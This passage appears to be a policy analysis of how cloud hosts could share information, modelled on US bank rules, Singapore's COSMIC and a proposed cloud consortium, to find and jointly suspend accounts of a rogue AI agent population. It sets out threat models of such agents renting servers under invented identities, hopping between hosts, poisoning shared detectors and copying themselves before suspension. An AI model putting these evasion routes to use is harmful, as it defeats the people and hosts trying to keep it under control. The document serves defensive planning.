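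A 314(a) request usually starts with a law enforcement agency investigating money laundering or terrorism. The regulation, *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal rules), requires the agency to certify that it has credible evidence against each person or company it names. The agency must also supply details such as a date of birth, so that banks can tell apart people with the same name.

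FinCEN announces new requests on a secure website every two weeks, according to its fact sheet (2025). Each bank searches for accounts that the suspects have held in the past twelve months and for certain transactions in the past six. It has two weeks to report a match and doesn't reply if it finds none. A match gives the police only a lead, and they still need a subpoena or another legal order to obtain the bank's documents.

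A bank doesn't have to close a suspect's account or refuse to open a new one because FinCEN asked about them. It may consider the request when deciding, but it must not tell the customer that FinCEN asked.

If hosts were under a similar duty, an agency that had the wallet addresses and login keys from C's 40 accounts could make all five hosts search for them, including E, which might never join a voluntary scheme. The deadline would have to be far shorter than two weeks, and someone would still have to persuade or order the hosts to suspend any accounts they found.

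### Section 314(b): one bank to another

Suppose a new customer of Bank X receives eight transfers from strangers in one morning and sends all the money to an account at Bank Y by noon. X suspects that the customer is laundering money from a scam. Y can see where the money went next, but it can't see the eight transfers into the customer's account at X.

Both banks must already have registered with FinCEN. A registration lasts one year, according to the regulation *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* in the eCFR. X must take reasonable steps to check that Y has registered, either by finding Y on FinCEN's list or by asking Y. X can then describe the transfers and name the customer. Y may answer but is not required to.

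Y may use what it learns only to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to meet its other duties under the same body of rules. It can't use the information to win X's business customers, for example. Both banks must keep the information secure and confidential.

If the exchange leads Y to suspect that its own customer is laundering money, Y must normally file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to FinCEN. X and Y may discuss the facts behind such a report, but they may not reveal to each other that it exists unless they are preparing it jointly. X can therefore tell Y that the eight transfers look like the proceeds of a scam, but not that X has reported the customer.

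A bank that follows these steps has a safe harbour, so it isn't liable for sharing the information or for failing to tell the customer. It loses this protection if it doesn't register, check the other bank, or follow the rules on use and security. The regulation doesn't extend the protection to Y's decision to close an account, so if the customer sued over the closure, Y would probably need another defence, such as the terms of its contract.

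A bank that receives a name under section 314(a) may discuss that person with another bank under section 314(b), provided it doesn't reveal that the government asked about them.

### FinCEN's guidance of June 2026

Many banks were reluctant to share suspicions of fraud because they doubted that the safe harbour covered such sharing, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued a new fact sheet stating that the safe harbour does cover it. FinCEN reasons that fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds people launder, so a bank that suspects fraud doesn't have to find the laundered money first. Banks were evidently sharing such suspicions anyway, since Pape (2026), in *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud*, reports that by FinCEN's count most of what banks share under the programme concerns fraud.

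Banks may share several kinds of data that a host would also have. Sidley's *Beyond AML*, a law firm's summary of the guidance, lists IP addresses, device numbers, alerts from monitoring systems, and decisions to open or close an account. Banks may share these while the activity is still going on. They may also warn a bank where the suspect has no account, according to *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), by the law firm McDermott. Under a similar rule, C could warn a sixth host before the agents arrived there. Jones Walker's *FinCEN Guidance To Help Financial Institutions Eliminate Fraud Through Section 314(b)* (2026) describes using the programme to pursue repeat offenders who move between institutions to avoid detection, which is the banking version of provider hopping.

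The protection is less certain than the fact sheet suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former official at one of the US bank regulators, told American Banker that the statute covers suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself, and that no court has ever tested the safe harbour. A later administration could rewrite the guidance. Even a bank that follows every rule may have to pay to defend itself in court, whether it wins or loses. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, has therefore asked Congress to write a clear protection into law. Hosts would have even more reason to want one, since a small host can't afford many lawsuits.

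### How much banks use the two programmes

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives figures for the year that ended in September 2025.

| | Section 314(a) | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Law enforcement or the Treasury, through FinCEN | A financial institution |
| What the others must do | Search their records | Nothing |
| Institutions taking part | 13,887 | More than 7,200 registered |
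| Use during the year | 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects | More than 65,480 suspicious activity reports that mention an exchange |
| Other figures | 64,259 positive responses | More than 1,690 institutions mentioned an exchange in a report |

Government requests have become more frequent. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reports 9,091 requests from late 2002 to June 23, 2026. More than a tenth of them came in fiscal 2025.

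Many institutions seem to register for voluntary sharing but seldom share, even allowing for unreported exchanges. Fewer than a quarter of registered institutions mentioned an exchange in a report, and those reports were about 1.4% of the 4.8 million that FinCEN received. These figures probably understate how often banks share, because a bank can use what it learned without mentioning the exchange, and sometimes concludes after an exchange that there is nothing to report.

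These figures measure activity, but not how many crimes the exchanges stopped or how many innocent customers lost an account, so they can't establish whether the programme works. US regulators still want more of this sharing. On July 9, 2026, the FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, encouraged the banks it oversees to take part (FDIC, 2026), and Sidley expects that FDIC examiners may start asking banks about their sharing policies.

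### FS-ISAC and cyber threats

Banks also exchange data through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that the industry set up in 1999. Its members warn one another about attacks on the banks themselves. A typical warning might contain the address of a fake login page or the hash of a piece of malware, whereas a bank sharing under section 314(b) names a customer it suspects. Congress wrote a separate law for cyber-threat data, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

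Hosts would find it harder than banks to separate cyber-threat indicators from customer information. If a rogue agent attacks a website from a machine at C, the website's owner would treat the machine's IP address as a threat indicator, but C would know it as a customer's address. C could share the address and the attack tool through an exchange like FS-ISAC. To share details of the wallet used to pay for the machine, C would need legal protection closer to section 314(b).

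### COSMIC in Singapore

Section 314(b) leaves each bank to judge when a suspicion is strong enough to share. Singapore set a minimum threshold for sharing on COSMIC, a platform that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, built with six large commercial banks. At launch, sharing was voluntary and covered three risks in business banking, including the misuse of companies and of trade finance (MAS, 2024).

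A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets a set threshold. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* explains that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) gives the signs and thresholds to the banks privately, so that criminals can't learn how to stay below them. When a customer meets these conditions, a bank can ask another bank for information, send information unprompted, or put the customer on a watchlist that alerts all the participants.

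Under MAS's 2021 proposal, banks would have to give their reasons with every message and check new and existing customers against the watchlist. A watchlist entry would contribute to a bank's own assessment of the customer, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*. The platform would also automatically alert MAS when it detected a large suspicious network spanning several banks, a step that Section 314(b) does not include.

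COSMIC protects a bank from civil suits over what it discloses if its suspicion met the threshold and it acted in good faith and with reasonable care, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill introduced to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. These conditions give banks a reason to check their suspicions before sharing them, which a safe harbour that depended only on registration would not. MAS also planned to make sharing mandatory in higher-risk cases, according to the firm's *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*.

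A threshold only works if one bank can see enough to reach it. The 20 nearly idle accounts at E would show almost no warning signs, so E could never start an exchange about them, although it could find them by checking a watchlist. Singapore is testing a method that doesn't need an initial suspicion. The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reports that five banks are pooling transaction data so that AI models can look for patterns no single bank can see. Hosts could do the same with sign-up and payment records, but that would also pool data on every honest customer.

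### The British and European rules

Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets a bank share information when another bank requests it and has reason to think the first bank holds something useful. A bank may also warn others unprompted, but only after it has decided to restrict or refuse service to the customer over a concern about economic crime, or if it would have done so had the customer not already left. The act removes liability for breach of confidence but leaves data protection law in force. Under a similar rule, C could warn the other hosts only after deciding to suspend its 40 accounts. This would keep C from spreading suspicions it didn't believe, but if C suspended them before the other hosts had searched their records, it would alert the agents too early.

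The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, most of which applies from July 2027, lets banks form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers. The partners must notify their supervisors and assess the effect on privacy before they start. A bank must assess a partner's information itself before using it to make a decision that affects a customer. Lantern has a similar rule for technology companies, but the EU rule for banks will be law.

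### Innocent people shut out of banking

When banks share suspicions, an innocent person can be shut out of every bank at once, because other banks may repeat one bank's mistake. Someone without a bank account has trouble receiving wages and paying rent.

Banks also have a financial reason to close accounts too readily. If an account earns a bank $50 a year and an investigation costs $500, closing the account is cheaper even when the customer is probably innocent. The American Banker opinion piece *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* predicts that ordinary customers who bring in little profit will be the first to face tighter restrictions and faster closures. The piece is about suspicion in general, but a warning from another bank would add to the pressure to close an account.

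Section 314(b) protects a bank that doesn't tell a customer it has shared information about them, so the customer may never find out. In Singapore, an MAS spokesperson argued that telling people they were on the COSMIC list could help criminals cover their tracks, according to The Straits Times' *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*. She added that legitimate transactions should not trigger sharing. But customers listed by mistake can't correct an entry they don't know about.

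Asking the customer for an explanation is a partial remedy that doesn't require the bank to reveal the list. According to the law firm Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT*, MAS proposed requiring banks to ask for one because warning signs can have innocent causes. A bank that asks about a strange payment gives an honest customer the chance to produce an invoice.

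US banks have often told customers less than the law allows. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators clarified the secrecy rules in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. A bank may tell a customer that it is closing the account because of suspected fraud, and may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions, as long as it doesn't reveal that it filed a report. The statement doesn't require banks to disclose any of this.

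Explaining a suspicion is riskier for hosts, because it could warn the other copies of a rogue agent. The hosts could wait to explain until all of them had acted, when a warning would do less harm. They could also let a customer keep its machines at a second host running under close watch until someone had heard its appeal.

### Where the comparison with hosts fails

Hosts could copy much of section 314(b) unchanged, including its register of participants, check on the recipient, short list of permitted uses and duty of secrecy. Host C could then send A, B, D and E its wallet addresses and its decision to suspend, and each could search its own records. But the market for rented computers lacks several features of banking that make section 314(b) work.

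FinCEN can readily tell whether an applicant is a real bank because banks need a licence, but almost anyone can resell servers. A shell company of the kind METR thought rogue agents could use might qualify as a host by reselling a few machines. If it joined the scheme, the agents would receive every warning about themselves. The organisers would therefore have to vet applicants much more strictly than FinCEN does, which would tend to exclude small resellers like E.

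Banks must also verify who their customers are, but no general rule requires US cloud companies to do so. A 314(a) request works because a bank can search for a name and a date of birth. The 60 accounts at A all have different names, so a search for one name would miss the other 59. Hosts would have to search for payment tokens, keys and patterns of behaviour, which agents can change more easily than a person can change a date of birth.

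When Bank X sends money to Bank Y, X knows from the transfer which bank to contact. A customer who leaves one host for another creates no such record, so the first host would have to send its warning to every host in the scheme, and more companies would see each mistaken warning. A few links between hosts do exist, such as traffic between their machines or payments from a common wallet.

Banks can also recover what the criminal took. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported over $362.6 million to its programme for tracing stolen funds, and foreign partners froze $182.2 million of it. Freezing a server that holds a rogue AI model is less effective than freezing money, because any copies of the model at other hosts keep running, while a criminal can't spend frozen money from another account.

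The largest difference is that banks face penalties for doing nothing. They must look for money laundering and report it, and in fiscal 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on a bank, a card club and a cash-transport company. Exchanging information under section 314(b) helps a bank meet that duty. A host that ignores C's warning usually keeps a paying customer and breaks no comparable rule. Since many registered banks appear to share little even under this pressure, a voluntary scheme for hosts might attract members but produce few warnings. But fear of penalties is also one reason banks close innocent customers' accounts, so hosts that didn't face penalties would have less reason to suspend an account on a weak suspicion.

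## Proposed exchanges for cloud and AI companies

US banks share suspicions with each other partly because regulators can fine them for missing money laundering. In 2024 the US government proposed a different incentive for hosts. They would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, but a host with a good enough programme against abuse could be exempt, and joining an exchange with other hosts would count in its favour. Kelly and Saade's study for the Institute for Security and Technology works out how that exchange might operate, and appears to be the only detailed design for hosts.

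### Executive Order 13984 and the proposed rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. According to Kelly and Saade, the hackers open an account, use it and abandon it before anyone can investigate, and their traffic looks domestic because it comes from an American machine. The order directed the Department of Commerce to propose rules requiring hosts to verify foreign customers and keep records about them.

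The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal in January 2024 and took comments until the end of April. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces much of the text. A host would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have to record the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

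Hosts could use these records to find linked accounts. The draft generally stops hosts from passing the records to outsiders, but makes an exception when a host shares threat information with other US hosts or "relevant consortia". This exception is much weaker than the banks' safe harbour because it removes only a restriction that the rule itself would create, and gives a host no defence if a customer sues under another law.

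The duty would end once a host concluded that a customer and its owners were American. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in its comments on the draft that abusers would invent American identities or recruit Americans to sign up for them. A rogue AI agent would have to invent an identity anyway, so it could just as easily invent an American one.

A host could avoid the identity checks by showing the Secretary of Commerce that it ran an effective abuse-deterrence programme. In deciding, the secretary would consider whether the host belonged to a consortium for sharing and analysing data while protecting privacy.

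The Department of Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule on customer identification. AGORA listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 names the three most important actions planned by the bureau in charge, and the rule isn't one of them. This is weak evidence that the department has dropped the rule, since an agency can keep working on a rule that isn't a priority. Executive Order 13984 was still in force in early 2025, although Trump had already revoked a later order that added duties for hosts whose foreign customers train large AI models.

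The same bureau issued a different rule in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it targets Chinese and certain other companies that rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will provide such companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips supply. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), which adds that suppliers may now have to ask about their customers' customers. But these questions concern the nationality of very large buyers. If the rogue population in the five-host case ran two H100s on each of its 70 GPU accounts at C and D, it would use 140 chips, far below the limit.

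### Whether identity checks would deter abuse

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early case for know-your-customer checks on computing power. They proposed that companies renting out very large amounts of it for AI verify their customers, so that governments could see who was developing the most capable models. Governments could then restrict particular users, whereas export controls on chips affect whole countries. Like the November rule, this proposal concerns big customers. The argument for checking ordinary customers is that using a false identity takes money and effort, and that police can use the records to pursue an abuser after the account has closed.

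Hosts reply that the checks would cost a great deal and deter few abusers. Kelly and Saade report that US cloud companies worry strict checks would be extremely burdensome and would annoy allied countries, because only foreign customers would face them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank, argues that the rule could divert staff and money from work that catches attackers. ITIF also doubts that the rule would stop Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and careful methods to stay hidden for a long time. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade body, asks the Commerce Department for clearer guidance on how a host could qualify for the exemption.

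The companies that would pay for the checks have an interest in calling them useless. Volt Typhoon is also an unusually hard test because its hackers are skilled and work for a state. A check that fails against them may still stop many ordinary criminals.

A rogue AI population might be able to afford the extra cost. If a false identity good enough to pass the checks costs $100, replacing all 200 accounts would cost $20,000. By comparison, renting one A100 chip on each of the 70 GPU accounts would cost $50,400 a month at the lowest price Air and colleagues give, $720 per chip for thirty days. Identity checks would therefore be a noticeable expense but probably would not stop the population. They would hurt it more if hosts compared records, because the agents could not then reuse an identity at D that C had already rejected.

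### Kelly and Saade's consortium

Kelly and Saade spent about a year consulting a working group made up mostly of hosts, plus an expert on the checks financial firms make. They don't name the members. Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, paid for part of the project. Kelly and Saade conclude that a consortium would achieve more than identity checks, but hosts would prefer that conclusion too, so it needs independent support. The working group is a better source on what hosts might be willing to do.

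The consortium would begin with US hosts of all sizes and might later admit large, reputable foreign ones. Cybersecurity firms could join after that, because they can see the hijacked routers and other equipment that attackers combine with rented servers. Kelly and Saade would have government agencies exchange tips with the consortium but, for legal and privacy reasons, not join it. They would rather have an existing organisation run the consortium than spend time creating a new one.

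They divide its development into three stages: "crawl", "walk" and "run". In the first, interested hosts form a working group, exchange advice and open a basic channel for warnings. An analyst at C could use the channel to ask A about a suspicious wallet. In the second, working groups deal with law, engineering and common data formats, and the hosts try out sharing software in a test environment. In the third, analysts at every member can reach one another at any hour, and warnings go straight to the hosts that need them or into a shared store. Software would also connect the members' detection systems.

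The plan covers account identifiers, at least in principle. Kelly and Saade endorse a list of good practices drafted by several hosts. The list recommends that a host's terms of service provide for sharing "necessary account information" with other hosts to prevent similar abuse. But the plan doesn't define which details are necessary or how strong a suspicion must be before a host shares them. COSMIC sets a threshold for suspicion, and Lantern requires a human to review each signal first.

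The plan has no procedure for suspending accounts together. Even in the final stage, when C could warn the other hosts within seconds, A might suspend its 60 accounts while B was still checking its 50. When the agents at A went silent, the agents at B would realize that the hosts had discovered them.

Resellers are a further difficulty because they can't see what their customers' machines do. Kelly and Saade expect that a reseller would have to rely on the larger host whose machines it sells. If E resold A's machines, A could monitor E's customers for E. If E bought from a host outside the consortium, nobody in the scheme would see E's 20 nearly idle accounts.

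The plan's main incentive also depends on a rule that still appears to be only a proposal. Kelly and Saade wanted the department to pause the one-year deadline for identity checks while a host set up its abuse-deterrence programme, and to give the host a chance to fix any faults before losing its exemption. Without these changes, they expected hosts to choose identity checks as the legally safer option. Without a final rule, hosts have no identity checks to avoid, so they have no new reason to build the consortium.

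### How federated learning works

A detector trained on five hosts' accounts should recognise more kinds of abuse than one trained on a single host's. But if the hosts put their records in one place, they would expose their customers' data and their own business secrets. Kelly and Saade recommend federated learning, a way to train a shared model while each host keeps its records. It works as follows:

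1. A central server sends every host the same starting model. The model gives an account a risk score based on features such as how the customer paid and how soon they started a machine.
2. Each host trains its copy on its own accounts, which it has labelled as abusive or legitimate. Training changes the model's weights, and with them how much each feature counts.
3. Each host sends its new weights to the server but keeps the account records.
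4. The server merges the weights, usually by averaging them.
5. The server sends the merged model back to the hosts, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving.

A common method for merging the hosts' model weights gives each host influence in proportion to its data. If host k trains on nₖ accounts and gets the weight wₖ, and the hosts have N accounts in total, the merged weight is the sum of (nₖ/N) × wₖ over all hosts.

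Suppose only A, with 600,000 accounts, and C, with 2,000, take part. One feature is whether a customer pays from a new wallet and starts a GPU within minutes. At C, where 40 accounts are rogue, training gives this feature a weight of 3. At A, it rarely indicates abuse and gets a weight of 0.5. The merged weight is (600,000 × 0.5 + 2,000 × 3)/602,000, or about 0.51, so C's discovery has almost no effect on it.

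If both hosts had equal influence, the merged weight would be 1.75, and A would benefit from what C had learned. But any small reseller would then have as much influence as A. A shell company controlled by the rogue agents could join the scheme and send weights that made the agents' accounts look harmless, an attack called poisoning. Kelly and Saade list how to weight the members and how to prevent poisoning as questions the consortium would have to answer.

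Even if each host keeps its own records, someone who sees its weights may be able to infer something about those records. With differential privacy, each host adds random noise to its weights before sending them, which hides individual contributions but can make the model less accurate. Homomorphic encryption lets the server average the weights while they are still encrypted. This keeps them secret from the server but makes it harder for the server to notice suspicious weights from one member.

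Federated learning has worked in other fields. Kelly and Saade cite an experiment in which it improved participants' detection of malicious web links by an average of 8 to 15 percent. They also describe five medical institutions that jointly trained a model to classify breast density from about 100,000 scans without exchanging the images. But hosts each record their customers differently, whereas scans and web links have much the same form everywhere, so hosts would first have to agree on common names and definitions for their data.

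They would also have no confirmed rogue AI accounts to train on, and a model trained on fraudsters and human hackers would detect rogue agents only if the agents behaved similarly.

Better detection would still leave many false alarms. In the earlier example, only about 8% of the payment indicator's flags at A were correct. If federated learning halved the false alarms without missing more rogue accounts, about 15% would be correct, and A's list would still include about 300 innocent customers.

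A better detector also wouldn't identify which accounts belonged to the population that C had found. If the shared model gives one of host B's customers a high score, B learns that the account resembles abusive accounts elsewhere, but not that the customer paid from the same wallet as C's 40 accounts. The hosts have to compare wallets to learn that. The model can't determine whether the evidence justifies a suspension or when the hosts should act. Kelly and Saade leave open whether it should recommend actions and whether it should have to explain its alerts. B would need an explanation to deal fairly with a customer who appealed.

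### Other exchanges for AI and cloud companies

There are several other exchanges for AI companies and cloud hosts, some working and some only proposed. An ISAC is the same kind of body as the banks' FS-ISAC.

| Exchange | Latest known status | What it shares | Who takes part | Account identifiers or joint suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Announced in March 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities of advanced AI | Large AI developers | Neither is a stated purpose |
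| Gold Eagle | Launched in July 2026 | Software vulnerabilities and fixes | US agencies, AI and cybersecurity companies, critical infrastructure | Neither is a stated purpose |
| SAFE | Draft proposal, August 2026 | AI security incidents and near misses | Open to the AI industry | Neither is in the draft principles |
| AI-ISAC | Planned in July 2025 | Threats to AI systems | AI developers and US security agencies, in one version | Not specified |
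| AI threat fusion centre | Proposed in July 2026 | Intelligence on the misuse of AI | US government and leading AI companies | Not specified |
| Cloud Security Alliance abuse group | Online community in 2021, with plans for an Abuse ISAC | Experience of abuse on cloud platforms | Members of the alliance | No mechanism announced |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies run the largest clouds, so A and B might belong to it, but a neocloud or a small reseller like E probably would not.

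Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for software flaws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials want to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws, and to have government and industry engineers decide which to fix first. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* adds that developers of open-source AI models are taking part. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities.

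Companies take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not yet explained who would run it day-to-day or how it would protect sensitive data. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the main legal protections for sharing cyber-threat information were authorised only until September 30, 2026. C's discovery would not fit the clearinghouse anyway, because the agents rented their 40 accounts in the ordinary way and there is no software flaw to fix. If they had broken into machines, as Palisade's agents did, Gold Eagle could have helped close the flaw they used.

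SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is more relevant to the problem of rogue agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published the plan on August 4, 2026. Companies would report incidents confidentially, notify any organisation affected, and study the causes together. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for others to use.

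Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a limit and fails rarely makes the news. He argued that such failures often have "no signature to match". This is less true of an agent that rents its own servers, because it leaves payment details and login keys that another host can look for. SAFE's organisers want to focus on learning instead of blame or enforcement, which should make companies more willing to admit mistakes. But a host that wanted others to suspend accounts would need a different forum. The promise to notify affected organisations could help if it covered hosts whose customers appeared in an incident report.

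The next two exchanges in the table would mainly connect AI companies with government. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommend that the department establish one. They want AI developers and security agencies to exchange intelligence on threats such as attempts to tamper with models.

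Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and Hersman argues that both sides had to improvise the rules because they had no shared account of the facts. She is most concerned about biological weapons, where companies and government have no established way to share information. Her proposal might help a developer learn that a hostile state was trying to misuse its model, but it was not designed to help C find the same customer at D.

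The Cloud Security Alliance's group came closest in purpose to a host exchange. *Abuse in the Cloud* (Stojanovic and Cureton, 2021) describes a phishing kit that spread its parts across several companies. One company's service sent the text messages, another hosted the fake login page, and a third processed the form. The stolen passwords went to several free email addresses and to a free database at yet another company. Each company could see only a customer using its service normally.

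Stojanovic and Cureton, who worked at the software company Salesforce, blamed "corporate jurisdiction", meaning that each host's contracts protecting customers' privacy and confidentiality also shield abusers. They invited other companies to help form an Abuse ISAC. Four years later, Kelly and Saade judged that neither of two US government cyber-sharing hubs was doing this kind of work with hosts in general. They recommended that hosts make more use of existing trust groups, in which analysts from different companies share information. C's analysts could report the 40 accounts to such a group, but would reach only the hosts whose staff belonged to it.

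## Suspending accounts at once, and moves to a new host

Once C has shared its findings, the hosts still have to choose when to act on them. They can make a coordinated suspension at a time agreed in advance, or a staggered one in which each host acts as soon as it is satisfied with the evidence.

### Where the time goes

The delay before a suspension has five parts. The times in this table are invented for the five-host case.

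| Part | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | C notices that 40 of its accounts have the same operator | 10 days |
| Sharing | C sends the wallets and login keys to the other hosts | 1 hour |
| Confirmation | Each host searches its own records and checks the matches | 4 hours at A, 30 hours at E |
| Decision | Someone with authority at each host approves the suspension | 2 hours |
| Execution | Software stops the machines and blocks the logins | 10 minutes |

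If every host acts when it is ready, A suspends its accounts about 26 hours before E does. In Palisade's experiment, a small model spread across four machines in under three hours, so the agents at E would have ample time to copy themselves elsewhere once A's machines stopped responding. If the hosts wait for one another, no host acts until E is ready. They could set a deadline of 12 hours and act without E, but the population would keep its 20 reserve copies.

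The hosts have to suspend the accounts at the same time, but they can search their records and approve the suspension at different times, as long as they do nothing beforehand that the agents can notice, such as slowing an account's traffic or asking for an identity document.

AI companies have begun to shorten some of these steps for their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's staff must now pause suspicious activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A host could not safely copy this rule, because most flags on its customers may be wrong and each pause could interrupt a customer's business.

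Detection is harder to speed up. According to Axios, Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The system missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is easier to design a monitor for an attack the company has already studied.

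### Waiting to find every account

Waiting to find all the accounts before suspending them helps only if the hosts find accounts faster than the agents open them. Suppose the hosts have found 150 of 200 accounts and find 10 more each day, while the agents open 15 a day. After five days the hosts know of 200 accounts, but there are now 275, so a suspension would miss 75 accounts instead of 50. If the hosts found 25 a day, they would know of all 275 by then.

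The hosts can't observe how fast the whole population is growing, but they can estimate it from the opening dates of the accounts they know. Those accounts may belong to the more careless agents. While the hosts wait, the agents continue to defraud people. But suspending accounts early can end an investigation before the police have what they need. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* assumes that the disconnection of a criminal host in 2008 cut short any police inquiries into its customers.

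### The chance that one account survives

Even a well-planned joint action will probably miss something. Suppose each of the 200 accounts has a 2% chance of escaping, independently of the others. The chance that none escapes is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 98%. On average, four escape. For an even chance of catching all 200, the hosts would have to cut the escape rate to about 0.35% per account.

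Escapes are unlikely to be independent. If a host searches for the wrong wallet or its software fails, it may miss all its accounts. Suppose each of the five hosts has a 2% chance of failing completely and otherwise catches every account. The average number of surviving accounts is still four, but the chance that any survive falls to about 10%. When a host fails, between 20 and 60 accounts survive.

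A survivor can rebuild the population only if it has a copy of the model, some money and a host that will accept it. Whether the population recovers therefore depends on how easily survivors can open new accounts.

### When provider hopping outpaces suspension

Provider hopping means moving to a new host after the old one suspends an account, or in expectation that it will. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that a customer refused by one provider can split its computing among several others.

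In a simple model of hopping between hosts, R is the average number of new accounts that each account opens before its host suspends it. The population of accounts grows despite suspensions if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

R = λ[c(1 − s)T₁ + (1 − c)T₀]

Here λ is the number of accounts that each running account tries to open per day. A fraction c of these attempts go to members of the sharing scheme, which refuse a fraction s of the attempts they receive. The remaining 1 − c go to hold-outs, the hosts outside the scheme, which accept everyone. An account lasts T₁ days at a member and T₀ days at a hold-out.

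The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that without sharing, each account makes one attempt every two days (λ = 0.5), every attempt succeeds, and an account lasts six days. Then R = 0.5 × 6 = 3, and the population grows quickly.

Now suppose that 80% of attempts go to members, which refuse 80% of them and suspend the resulting accounts after one day. Accounts at hold-outs still last six days. Out of 100 attempts, 16 succeed at members and 20 at hold-outs. These accounts run for 16 + 120 = 136 days in total and make 68 new attempts, so R = 0.68 and the population shrinks.

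The agents could respond by trying hold-outs more often. If only 60 of 100 attempts go to members, 12 of those succeed, as do all 40 attempts at hold-outs. These accounts run for 252 days in total and make 126 new attempts, so R is 1.26 and the population grows again.

With these figures, the population grows whenever more than about 31% of attempts go to hold-outs. Stricter screening by members can't make up for this. If 40% of attempts go to hold-outs, R is still 1.2 even when members refuse every attempt they receive. But if the hold-outs suspended accounts after four and a half days instead of six, R would fall from 1.26 to 0.96. Sending hold-outs good abuse reports may therefore reduce R more than improving members' screening.

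R also determines what happens after a joint action that leaves four survivors. If R is 0.68, they open eight or nine more accounts on average before the population dies out. If R is 1.26 and each account spreads its attempts evenly over its life, the population is back to 200 in roughly seven weeks. If R is 3, it takes about eight days.

The model assumes that all accounts behave alike, that the agents can always pay, and that hold-outs never run out of machines or learn from experience. Rent would limit a real population, as it did in Dogariu and Pouwelse's simulation. The model also leaves out dormant accounts such as those at E, which open nothing for months and could then restart everything. R is an average, so a handful of survivors might die out by chance even if R is above 1.

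### Cutting off a shared controller

Past takedowns give some idea of how quickly operators recover. All of them had human operators, and none involved a rogue AI.

In November 2008, the two companies that connected the Californian host McColo to the internet cut it off. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) explains that complaints about McColo's customers had been ineffective and the two companies acted after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. McColo's customers included the controllers of six major botnets. The hijacked computers in those botnets stopped sending spam when they lost contact with the controllers.

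After McColo went offline, Spamhaus measured a fall of about 60% in attempted spam deliveries. Google (2009) measured a fall of 70%, followed by a rise of 156% by January, which would put spam at about 77% of its old level. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) dates the start of the recovery to two weeks after the disconnection. Spam was back to its old level by the second half of March, about four months after the disconnection.

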